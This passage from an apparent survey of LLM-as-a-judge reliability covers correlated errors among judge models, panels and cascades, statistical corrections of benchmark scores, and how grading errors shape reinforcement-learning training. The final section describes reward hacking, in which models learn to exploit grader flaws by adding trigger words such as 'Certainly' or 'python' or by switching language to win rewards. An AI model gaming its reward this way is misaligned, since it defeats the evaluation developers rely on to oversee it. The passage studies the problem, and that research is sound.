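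The lasting differences on the completed items would still include repeated misreadings and different expectations about facts. Graders could find many of the misreadings by explaining their verdicts to each other, as in TASTE, and could state their factual expectations separately from their preferences. Asking them to mark every verdict they find acceptable would show whether graders who reverse their verdicts had a firm view to begin with. The differences that remain would be the best available estimate of taste. They would probably be largest in creative writing, which none of these studies covers.

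## Comparisons of errors between judges

A developer who can't remove a judge's errors may still be able to catch them with a second judge, but only if the two fail on different items. Otherwise the second judge confirms the mistakes, as repeated votes by one judge do. Two 2026 studies report very different rates of shared errors, but they measure different things, and the gap is much smaller on a common scale. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other judges repeated 96% of one judge's most confident errors, while *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%.

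### Classifiers and language models on the same criteria

Rao and Callison-Burch compared two kinds of judge on 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion from seven public benchmarks with human labels. Three were fast, cheap language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which work like classifiers. They return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation.

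Seven of the nine benchmark datasets have rating scales, and on all seven the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. The table shows average quadratic-weighted kappa for Jev and the three language models.

| Dataset | Judges with each other | Judges with labels | One rater with the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
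| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in chats about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in chats with a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

This pattern alone doesn't show that the judges share errors, because two perfect judges would agree completely with each other and still disagree with a noisy label. On four of the six datasets with several raters, the judges matched the labels better than a single rater matched the other raters.

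The confident errors are stronger evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each rating-scale dataset, for a total of 84 per model. The language models gave the same wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts on Jev's errors (96.0%) and 218 of 252 on the Decider's (86.5%). If the errors were independent, the expected rates would be 50.3% and 47.9%.

Those baselines are high because they include each model's general rating tendencies. Each baseline is the rate at which a language model gives the same wrong rating to other answers with the same criterion and human label, so if a model rates most 4s as 3s, the baseline includes that. The excess over the baseline therefore comes from particular answers that several judges misrate in the same way. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's confident errors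 and 79.8% of the Decider's.

However, repetition was most common among the errors a decision model was most confident about. Across all of Jev's errors, repetition exceeded the baseline by 19 to 34 percentage points on six datasets and by 9 points on the essays. Some of the confident errors may also not be errors. The datasets include individual human ratings for 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those 72.

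### What a 16% overlap means

In RuVerBench, the average overlap between the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. The study gives no formula and no chance baseline. The usual measure of overlap is the number of items that both judges get wrong, divided by the number that at least one of them gets wrong. If two judges have error rates $a$ and $b$ and fail independently, the expected overlap is about

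$$\frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

which is small whenever errors are rare. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of items would overlap by only about 4%. If the three models' balanced accuracies are a fair guide to their error rates, chance would produce an average overlap of about 4% on reports and 7% on transcripts. The reported overlaps are three to four times as large.

The models therefore share errors. The researchers conclude that failures depend more on each model's tendencies than on the inherent difficulty of the criteria, but low overlap in errors can't establish this without a baseline.

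To compare RuVerBench with the 96%, we need the share of one judge's errors that another judge repeats. For two judges with equal error rates and an overlap of $o$, that share is $2o/(1+o)$, or about 28% on reports and 34% on transcripts. If the judges erred independently, it would be about 7% and 13%. If the 16% and 21% reported for RuVerBench were this share instead of the overlap, they would still be above chance.

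### Do yes/no criteria make errors more independent?

The remaining difference might come from the kind of criterion. RuVerBench has clear yes/no criteria and carefully checked labels, whereas the 96% comes from rating scales, where the raters may have followed conventions that the judges' rubrics didn't state.

Rao and Callison-Burch's data allow a partial test, because their HealthBench criteria are yes/no. On these criteria, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with 24.8% expected by chance. That is about half the share on the rating scales, but it is still about 20 points above chance, close to the excess estimated for RuVerBench. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two baselines differ and the HealthBench figure covers only confident errors. The test also provides little evidence about cleaner labels, because HealthBench's labels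 are majority votes of two to five physicians.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses cleaner labels to measure the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers and the correct choice is known, the average correlation among nine models was 0.44. On three sets of sentence puzzles that people often answer differently, it was 0.33 to 0.39. So judges' errors can be correlated even when there are only two options and a clear answer. RuVerBench's overlaps imply a lower correlation, roughly 0.23 to 0.25, but the models and tasks differ too.

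How many errors judges share may depend more on the direction of the errors than on the format. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to be strict, while Gemini and Claude tended to be permissive. Strict and permissive errors can't overlap, because a strict error fails a criterion the answer meets and a permissive error passes one it doesn't meet. On rating scales, by contrast, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people on six of the seven datasets. Judges that err in the same direction will share more errors.

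None of these comparisons isolates the cause. A direct test would have the same judges grade the same answers on a scale and with yes/no questions such as "Does this deserve at least a 4?" The judges would use each format with and without the instructions that the human raters followed.

### How much a panel adds

Correlated errors reduce what a panel can contribute. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, Kohli estimates the number of independent votes they are worth as

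$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

For the nine models, which came from seven companies, this gives the equivalent of 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, depending on the dataset. With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. RuVerBench's three models would be equivalent to about two.

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between judges' errors. On one set of puzzles, the average correlation was only 0.05 higher within a company than between companies, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 items in that set, 9.1% of their verdicts differed from the majority of 100 human labels. People disagree on some of these items, so not every difference is a clear mistake.

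On RewardBench, the panel's majority was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%, but a developer needs human labels to identify the best judge. On the first set of puzzles, the panel scored 72.0%, about the same as the best judge (71.8%) and 4.5 points above the average judge. A panel can therefore help a developer who doesn't know which model to trust. Weighting the judges by their estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between a panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy Kohli predicted for independent judges. Kohli's models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be more alike or less alike than these.

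RuVerBench didn't test a panel of different models, but the overlaps between its judges' errors allow a rough estimate. On research reports, a majority vote of the three leading models would be right between 94% and 98% of the time, depending on how often all three are wrong together. Gemini alone scores 94.7%. On coding transcripts, the range is 87% to 95%, compared with 89.4% for GPT-5.4 alone. Using a panel instead of one of these models might remove half of the errors or add a few.

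A cheaper arrangement is a cascade, in which one judge grades everything and passes only its uncertain verdicts to a second judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades starting with a decision model, with one of the three fast language models as the second judge. None beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the confidence threshold chosen on the same data used for scoring. With thresholds chosen on separate data, cascades starting with Jev gained at most 1.5 points in the main experiment and did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine datasets.

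Cascades with Jev gained little accuracy because a cascade improves on its second judge only where the first judge keeps a verdict and gets it right, and the second would have got it wrong. The best of these cascades had at most 14 such verdicts per rating-scale dataset. The Decider's cascades gained little because the Decider alone was already the best judge, or tied for best, on six datasets. The median verdict of a panel of several judges never significantly beat the most accurate judge. On seven datasets, however, a cascade that began with Jev matched the best language model at less than half the cost.

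A cascade that passes on only the items where judges disagree never rechecks a unanimous mistake. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested three small models as judges on false claims, each made by changing a number or a name in a true claim. All three judges accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as independent errors would predict when a number was changed, and 18 times as often when a name was changed. Their errors were about equally correlated for numbers (0.40) and names (0.37), but the multiple is larger for names because each judge rarely missed a changed name, so independent judges would almost never all miss the same one.

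When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference text for each claim, the models never unanimously accepted a false one. With texts found by an automatic search, the models still accepted fewer false claims, but they also rejected more true ones. New evidence can therefore correct a shared error that another vote would repeat. Zhou and Lin first test a panel on claims known to be false to find out whether it needs this extra check.

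### Agreement between models and agreement with people

When model judges share errors, their agreement with each other is a poor guide to their agreement with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models graded each answer on three rubrics. The task quality rubric tested whether the answer met checkable requirements. The researchers class the other two, on acceptable language and hallucinations (invented content), as subjective.

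| Correlation | Task quality | Acceptable language | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with judge | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Person with person | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Judge with person | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Average of five judges with average of two people | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| One person with average of two others | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

On the two subjective rubrics, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of that level. On task quality, it was 88%. The last two rows use the same human reference, so comparing them is a fair way to measure what a panel adds. The average of five judges beat a single person on task quality but not on the other rubrics.

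Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of such judges would fall short of one person on the subjective rubrics. For hallucinations, the predicted shortfall is only about 0.01 in correlation, extrapolated from just five judges. The contrast between objective and subjective rubrics also depends on a single objective rubric. Whether an answer contains invented facts is partly a factual question, yet the judges did much worse on it than on task quality. Perhaps performance depends instead on whether the judge has the evidence it needs, as the judge had in Zhou and Lin's experiment with reference texts.

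*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) examines why judges agree. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 graded texts that 32 models wrote for 100 tasks. Pairs of judges ranked the 32 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their scores for individual texts correlated at only 0.72.

The researchers then varied how much of the rubric the judges shared, using texts from two of the models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, their scores correlated at about 0.24. When all three had to use the same five headings, such as content and style, but still wrote their own criteria, the correlation rose to 0.62. Song and colleagues attribute 62% of the agreement to shared structure (the rise of 0.38 divided by 0.62) and describe much of the consensus as an illusion. But this result doesn't show that the shared verdicts are wrong, because judges who answer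 the same question should agree more than judges who answer different ones.

One of their cases does show a shared error. An investor pitch forecast rapid growth for a company offering after-school tutoring in China, where a 2021 policy had banned such businesses from making a profit. Claude gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 9.9. Song and colleagues then had each judge write down background knowledge about the subject before grading. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

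This procedure raised agreement between judges on educational and academic writing and slightly lowered it on literature. That fits the smaller gap on checkable rubrics but is hard to reconcile with the fall in agreement across all the texts. The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which scores were more accurate.

### Shared offsets and random errors

Suppose several judges rate how clear the water notices are, from 1 to 5. On notice $i$, judge $j$'s rating differs from the managers' average by

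$$b+s_i+r_{ij}$$

where $b$ is an offset that all the judges apply to every notice, $s_i$ is an error they all make on this particular notice, and $r_{ij}$ is random error that differs from judge to judge. If $s_i$ and $r_{ij}$ average zero and are unrelated, the mean squared error of an average of $k$ judges is

$$b^2+\text{Var}(s_i)+\frac{\text{Var}(r_{ij})}{k}$$

Adding judges shrinks only the last term. If the judges rate one level too low ($b=-1$) and the two variances are 0.25 and 0.5, going from one judge to nine lowers the error from 1.75 to 1.31. Adding one level to every rating would then lower it to 0.31.

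Rao and Callison-Burch's study of learners' essays shows how much an offset can matter. On average, Jev, Luna and DeepSeek rated the essays about one level lower than people did, and Gemini about half a level lower. These judges gave the exact human rating only 13% to 30% of the time, while individual raters matched their colleagues 51% of the time. But the judges put the essays in roughly the right order, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.72 between their total scores and the overall human scores.

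Comparing judges with each other can't reveal an offset they all share, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves the differences between judges unchanged. Human labels can reveal it, and a modest number may be enough. If the differences between a judge and people have a standard deviation of one level, 100 labelled items give the average offset to within about 0.2 levels. The measured offset also depends on how researchers round half-levels in the labels. On the essays, one version of the Decider was 0.46 levels too low when Rao and Callison-Burch rounded half-levels up, but almost exactly right when they rounded them down.

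How people rated can also help explain an offset. The essay rubric given to the judges described the top level of each criterion as "native-like facility", a phrase that the original rubric used only for the highest overall score. 36% of people's ratings were at levels 4 and 5, compared with at most 4% for Jev and the language models. If the wording caused this gap, it is a specification error, and restoring the original wording might fix it. Rao and Callison-Burch haven't tested that, and the wording can't be the whole cause, because the Decider received the same text and its best version was about as accurate as a human rater.

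Errors on particular items are harder to correct. A constant offset doesn't affect a correlation, so it can't explain why Mukherjee and colleagues' judges agreed so weakly with people on the subjective rubrics. On a separate set of health answers, three untrained judges had an average correlation of 0.08 with human ratings. One of them reached 0.18 after the researchers trained it on human labels and added human-rated examples to its prompt. Rescaling a trained judge's scores to fit human ratings did not produce the same gain.

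## What grading errors do to scores and rankings

A benchmark score averages hundreds or thousands of verdicts, so random mistakes partly cancel out, but systematic ones do not. Two rates determine how far systematic mistakes distort the score: sensitivity ($Se$), the judge's accuracy on met criteria, and specificity ($Sp$), its accuracy on unmet ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates.

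### From error rates to scores

If a system truly meets a share $q$ of the criteria, the judge will on average report a pass rate of

$$p=q\,Se+(1-q)(1-Sp)$$

The first term is the share of criteria passed correctly, and the second is the share passed wrongly. With $Se=0.9$ and $Sp=0.8$, a system that meets 60% of the criteria scores 0.54 + 0.08 = 62%, and one that meets 70% scores 0.63 + 0.06 = 69%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.

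The judge's errors multiply the gap between any two systems' pass rates by $J=Se+Sp-1$, known as Youden's J, which is 0.7 here. The judge overrates systems whose true pass rate is below 67% and underrates those above it. If $J$ is positive and $Se$ and $Sp$ are the same for every system, the ranking stays correct on average. But a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, so this judge needs about twice as many answers ($1/0.7^2$) as an error-free judge to detect it.

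Lenient judges shrink the gaps between models' scores much more. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback that models had written on students' faulty Python programs. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Human experts found 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback valid and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would report 93.2% and 95.0%, reducing the gap from 9 points to 2.

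### Correcting a score

Solving the equation for $q$ gives a correction:

$$q=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

For the observed 62%, the formula gives 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a small sample that people have also labelled.

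That sample adds its own uncertainty. Suppose the judge grades $n$ answers, and people label another $m_1$ answers as met and $m_0$ as unmet. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+q^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}+(1-q)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

More judge grades shrink only the first term, so reducing the other two requires more human labels. Dividing by $J^2$ magnifies all three. The table applies this formula to the system with a true pass rate of 60%, using 1,000 judge grades and a random sample of 200 other answers labeled by humans, about 120 of which are labeled "met".

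| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 62% | ±3.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Judge's score, corrected with the formula | 60% | ±8.0 points |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±5.2 points |

The raw score has the narrowest margin of error, but it is centered on the wrong number. The corrected score is less precise than the human labels alone, and even unlimited judge grades would only narrow its margin to ±6.8, no better than those labels. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected score to be more precise than the same number of human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated both rates for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and found none accurate enough to achieve this. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

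PPI++, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference, uses the same data more efficiently. It starts from the human average $\bar y$ and adjusts it:

$$\hat q=\bar y+\lambda\,(\bar z_{\text{all}}-\bar z_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar z_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's average over the large set, and $\bar z_{\text{labelled}}$ is its average over the answers that people labelled. If the judge rates the labelled answers higher than the rest, the labelled sample is probably unusually good, so the method lowers the human average. The weight $\lambda$ is small for a poor judge, so the result stays close to the human average.

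The older formula has one advantage over PPI++, which needs human labels from the system under test. The formula can reuse labels from another system with a different pass rate, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems. Where several verdicts are acceptable, both methods estimate only what the human labellers would have chosen.

### When a judge treats systems differently

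Suppose system A meets 70% of the criteria and system B meets 60%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both and a specificity of 0.8 for A, but only 0.6 for B, because B's failures are more plausible. A then scores 69% (0.63 + 0.06) and B scores 70% (0.54 + 0.16), which reverses the ranking. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens B's false lead, giving 70% for A and 71.4% for B.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more severe case on MMLU-Pro, an exam with known answers. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

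| Estimate of the gap | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge's $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and applying the same correction to both models more than doubled the error. Correcting each model's scores with its own error rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true value.

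Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them. A clear difference, as in biology, rules out a shared correction, which can still be unsafe when the difference is small. In maths, the difference could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still turned a near-tie into a clear win for Qwen.

A judge weaker than the systems it grades can even reverse their whole ranking, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove for one simple case in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right and marks systems by comparing their answers with its own. It then marks a system wrong wherever the system correctly answers a question the judge missed. A system that gets the same 80 right and 5 more has 85 correct answers, but the judge gives it 95 because they share the other 15 mistakes. A better system that gets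 the same 80 right and 15 more has 95 correct answers, but the judge gives it 85.

A judge can agree closely with people and still rank systems in the wrong order. If it agrees with the human labels on 90% of items for every system, it could overrate one system by 10 points and underrate another by 10. That level of agreement guarantees the right order only when the true gap is above 20 points. To guarantee it for a 2-point gap, agreement would have to exceed 99%. Real judges usually do better than this worst case, but the agreement rate alone doesn't establish whether a particular judge does.

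### How much human labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on what any correction can achieve. They assume that each verdict is yes or no, that people label a random sample, and that the method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average for every system. The judge's grades can then stretch the human labels by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

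where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. PPI++ reaches this limit when judge grades are unlimited.

Their main result is that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when a judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the system passes. Such a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many grades it gives. The proof also assumes that the judge agrees with people at least half the time.

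For example, suppose a system passes 90 of 100 items and the judge agrees with people on 90, so it makes 10 mistakes, as many as there are failures. If it catches all 10 failures, its mistakes must all be false alarms, and half of the 20 items it fails are fine. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. If the judge instead misses 5 failures and raises 5 false alarms, each human label counts as only 1.25.

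The limit rises as the judge improves relative to the system. For a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system, the proven bound is a factor of 4. Dorner and colleagues found that on the MMLU exam and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts raised the factor slightly.

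Rubric grading can avoid the limit because checking a criterion is often easier than meeting it. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 94.7%, matching the best balanced accuracy on RuVerBench's research reports. Each human label then counts for almost five when a system meets 60% of the criteria, but only about 1.8 when it meets 95%. The same judge therefore saves less labelling as systems improve, unless developers make the rubrics harder.

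### Spending a few labels well

The limit assumes a purely random sample, but a developer can use the judge's scores to choose which answers people label. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (October 2026), Liu, Zou and colleagues compared ways of doing this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 systems that answer questions with citations. The simplest method is to sort the answers into ten bins by judge score, have people label the same share of each bin, and average their labels, weighted by bin size. The judge's scores can't bias the average because it includes only human labels.

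Sampling without the bins raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62% on the preference data compared with this method, and nearly tripled it for one of the citation systems. With the bins, even the best possible linear correction would have reduced the error by only 1% to 5%. Binning and correction mostly use the same information, so a developer who does one gains little from adding the other.

Giving more labels to the bins where the judge seems unsure is riskier. Across the citation systems, this cut the error by as much as 50% and raised it by as much as 72%. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about the answers in its top bin, so that bin got 5 labels instead of 25, even though people rejected 23% of its answers. Liu and colleagues also found that scoring each system more accurately did not always help to identify the best one.

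A statistical test comparing systems on raw judge scores can easily find a difference where none exists. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased judges comparing equally good systems. With yes/no verdicts and a kappa of 0.81, which researchers often call "almost perfect" agreement, the test found a difference in about 37% of trials instead of the intended 5%. On rating scales, the risk of this error was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because a judge's bias is easier to detect when its scores are less noisy, and the test can't distinguish that bias from a real difference between systems.

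Tests based on prediction-powered inference kept the false-positive rate near 5%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 random human labels per system that the developer has not used to tune the judge. The judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, but not if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, 50 human labels within a set of 1,000 judged answers are about as informative as 81 human labels without the judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

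Correcting a known bias without human labels is less reliable. On SummEval's news summaries, length correlated with human scores at 0.79, so a judge that favours longer summaries may be partly right. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that removing the effect of length made it harder to find the best summaries. The correction helped only where people did not share the judge's preference.

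### The Singapore regression study

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate the quality of a new model without labelling any of its output. They had 14 models each write feedback on 366 faulty programs and then judge the feedback from all 14. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of those six took about 200 hours.

The regression treats the error-rate formula as a set of simultaneous equations. Each of the 196 combinations of writer and judge has an observed pass rate, and the 42 unknowns are the 14 writers' true pass rates and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The regression estimates these by fitting the observed rates while keeping the estimates close to the human results for the labelled models. Without any human labels, its estimates were off by up to 15.8 points because they counted the judges' leniency as quality.

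The worst single judge misestimated one model's pass rate by 17.6 points, and a majority vote of all 14 judges was off by as much as 14.8. Much of the majority vote's error came from missing or malformed verdicts, and repairing them cut its maximum error to 4.8 points. Rejecting feedback whenever four judges objected lowered the maximum error to 2.8 points. A regression achieved the same error with one labelled model and 1.2 points with five.

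The last comparison makes the regression look better than it is. With five models labelled, only one is left for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six. The models' scores were also close together, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4%. Ignoring the judges and guessing that each model's score equals the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points, only about one point worse than the regression.

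It also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every writer, an assumption that was badly wrong in Fiedler's biology test. If a new model's mistakes were harder to spot, its estimate would be too high, and nobody would notice without labelling some of its output.

### How rankings hide a judge's reasoning

All these corrections treat the verdict as a single number. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead examined whether a judge's overall verdicts follow from its own scores on the criteria. It audited Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests on which a judge compares each model's answer with a reference model's. In a single call, the judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict.

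The researchers used regression to predict the overall verdict from the five scores, allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The table shows the share of variation in the verdicts that the regression left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
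| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so a faithful judge could weight correctness heavily for code and style heavily for a poem. A single regression across all requests would count that change in weights as unexplained variation. The audit also recorded unreadable answers as ties, which adds noise. But changing weights can't easily explain why GPT-4o-mini was much more predictable than DeepSeek-R1-32B with the same prompt. The judges are now old, and newer ones may follow their own scores more closely.

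The mismatch disappears in the published ranking. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, which come from chess and give each player one number based on wins and losses. After this conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the differences between models. The criteria also ranked the models almost identically, with correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so five apparently separate scores contained little more information than one.

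Feuer and colleagues conclude that the conversion hides real uncertainty, but part of the effect is ordinary averaging. A random mismatch of one point on the five-point scale shrinks to about 0.04 points over 500 requests, and benchmarks are meant to remove such noise. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that affects every verdict, such as one for confident prose, and the resulting ranking would look just as stable. The audit therefore shows that a stable ranking is no evidence that the judge followed its rubric, although without human labels it can't show whether the rankings were wrong.

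### What a given accuracy can support

Large differences in average scores are the safest claim. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ between two systems by at most $\delta$, unequal treatment can shift the observed gap by at most $\delta$. A true gap $\Delta$ therefore keeps its direction, apart from sampling error, whenever

$$\Delta>\frac{\delta}{J}$$

With $J=0.7$ and rates that differ by up to 5 points between the two systems, grading errors can't reverse a true gap above about 7 points. For a judge that is 94.7% accurate on both met and unmet criteria, with rates that differ by up to 2 points, the threshold is 2.2 points. A developer needs human labels from both systems to estimate $\delta$, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

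Ranking systems with close scores takes far more evidence. With the first judge, a true gap of 2 points between systems scoring near 65% appears as 1.4 points. Each system would need about 8,900 independent verdicts to reduce the margin of error to that size, and a 1.4-point difference in the judge's error rates could still cancel the gap. Correcting for that difference with PPI++ would take roughly 2,200 human labels per system, even with unlimited judge grades. Using the same questions for both systems could reduce these numbers, but most developers would still lack the evidence to report anything but a tie.

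The reliability of a single verdict depends heavily on the system's pass rate. When a system meets 60% of the criteria, the first judge's "met" verdicts are right 87% of the time and its "not met" verdicts 84%. When the more accurate judge grades a system that meets 95% of the criteria, its "met" verdicts are almost always right, but only 48% of its "not met" verdicts are, because false alarms outnumber the few real failures. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests that model ratings may replace human ones where the stakes are low and the criteria well defined. A person should check the answer before a "not met" verdict blocks a product's release or lowers a student's grade.

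## What grading errors do to models trained on the grades

When a developer trains a model on a judge's grades, the model learns to write more of whatever scored well. A grading error that affects few answers at first can therefore come to affect most of them. The harm depends less on how often the judge errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

### From verdicts to rewards

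Researchers usually train on rubric grades with a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one request, the judge checks each against the rubric, and a program converts the verdicts into a reward, typically a weighted score like the one for the water notices. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also describes letting the judge read the whole rubric and set the reward itself.

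The program then subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ from each answer's reward $r_i$ and divides the result by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four notices score 0.7, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, their mean is 0.5 and their advantages are about +0.9, −0.5, +0.9 and −1.4. A constant error, such as scoring every notice 0.1 too low, does no harm here because it leaves the advantages unchanged. But if all four notices get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

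### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Suppose the judge checks only whether a notice gives the telephone number, and its mistakes don't depend on the wording. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, notices with the number get an average grade of 0.9, and notices without it get 0.2. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, the same factor $J$ that shrinks gaps between benchmark scores. The signal is weaker, but including the number still raises the average grade, and changing the wording does not. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that such random errors mainly slow learning as long as $J$ is positive. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, it learns the wrong answers.

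Now suppose the judge passes any notice that says "call the office", with or without a number, and makes no other mistakes. If 2% of notices contain the phrase but no number, this judge is 98% accurate, far better than the first. But the phrase alone earns the full reward, so training doesn't encourage the model to add the number. If the rubric also includes the 120-word limit, and the number takes a notice over it, leaving the number out scores higher. Training then favours notices with the phrase but no number, and as these become more common, the judge's accuracy on this criterion could fall from 98% towards zero.

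In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) created both kinds of error on purpose. They trained small models on arithmetic, using a program they had altered to misgrade some answers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the program rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese.

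Grading that accepted wrong answers containing a particular word did lasting damage to the models trained on it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with correct grading. It levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6% when the word was "python". The results differed because a model that opened with "Certainly" usually still did the sum, while one that wrote "python" produced imitation code and made up the code's output.

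The initial error rate didn't predict how much the errors harmed training. In another test, the program accepted wrong answers close to the right one, whether too high or too low. When it accepted only those on one side, it made fewer errors at the start but the result was worse, probably because this pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their training grades. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on programming tasks was 0.892 when the grader wrongly accepted 5% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 5% of good ones. The score was 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. Grades with 50% errors of each kind contain no information about correctness, so most of the 0.781 must come from elsewhere, such as what the model could already do. The drop in score from 5% to 30%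 errors was about a fifth of the drop from 5% to 50%. Nearly every figure comes from a single run.

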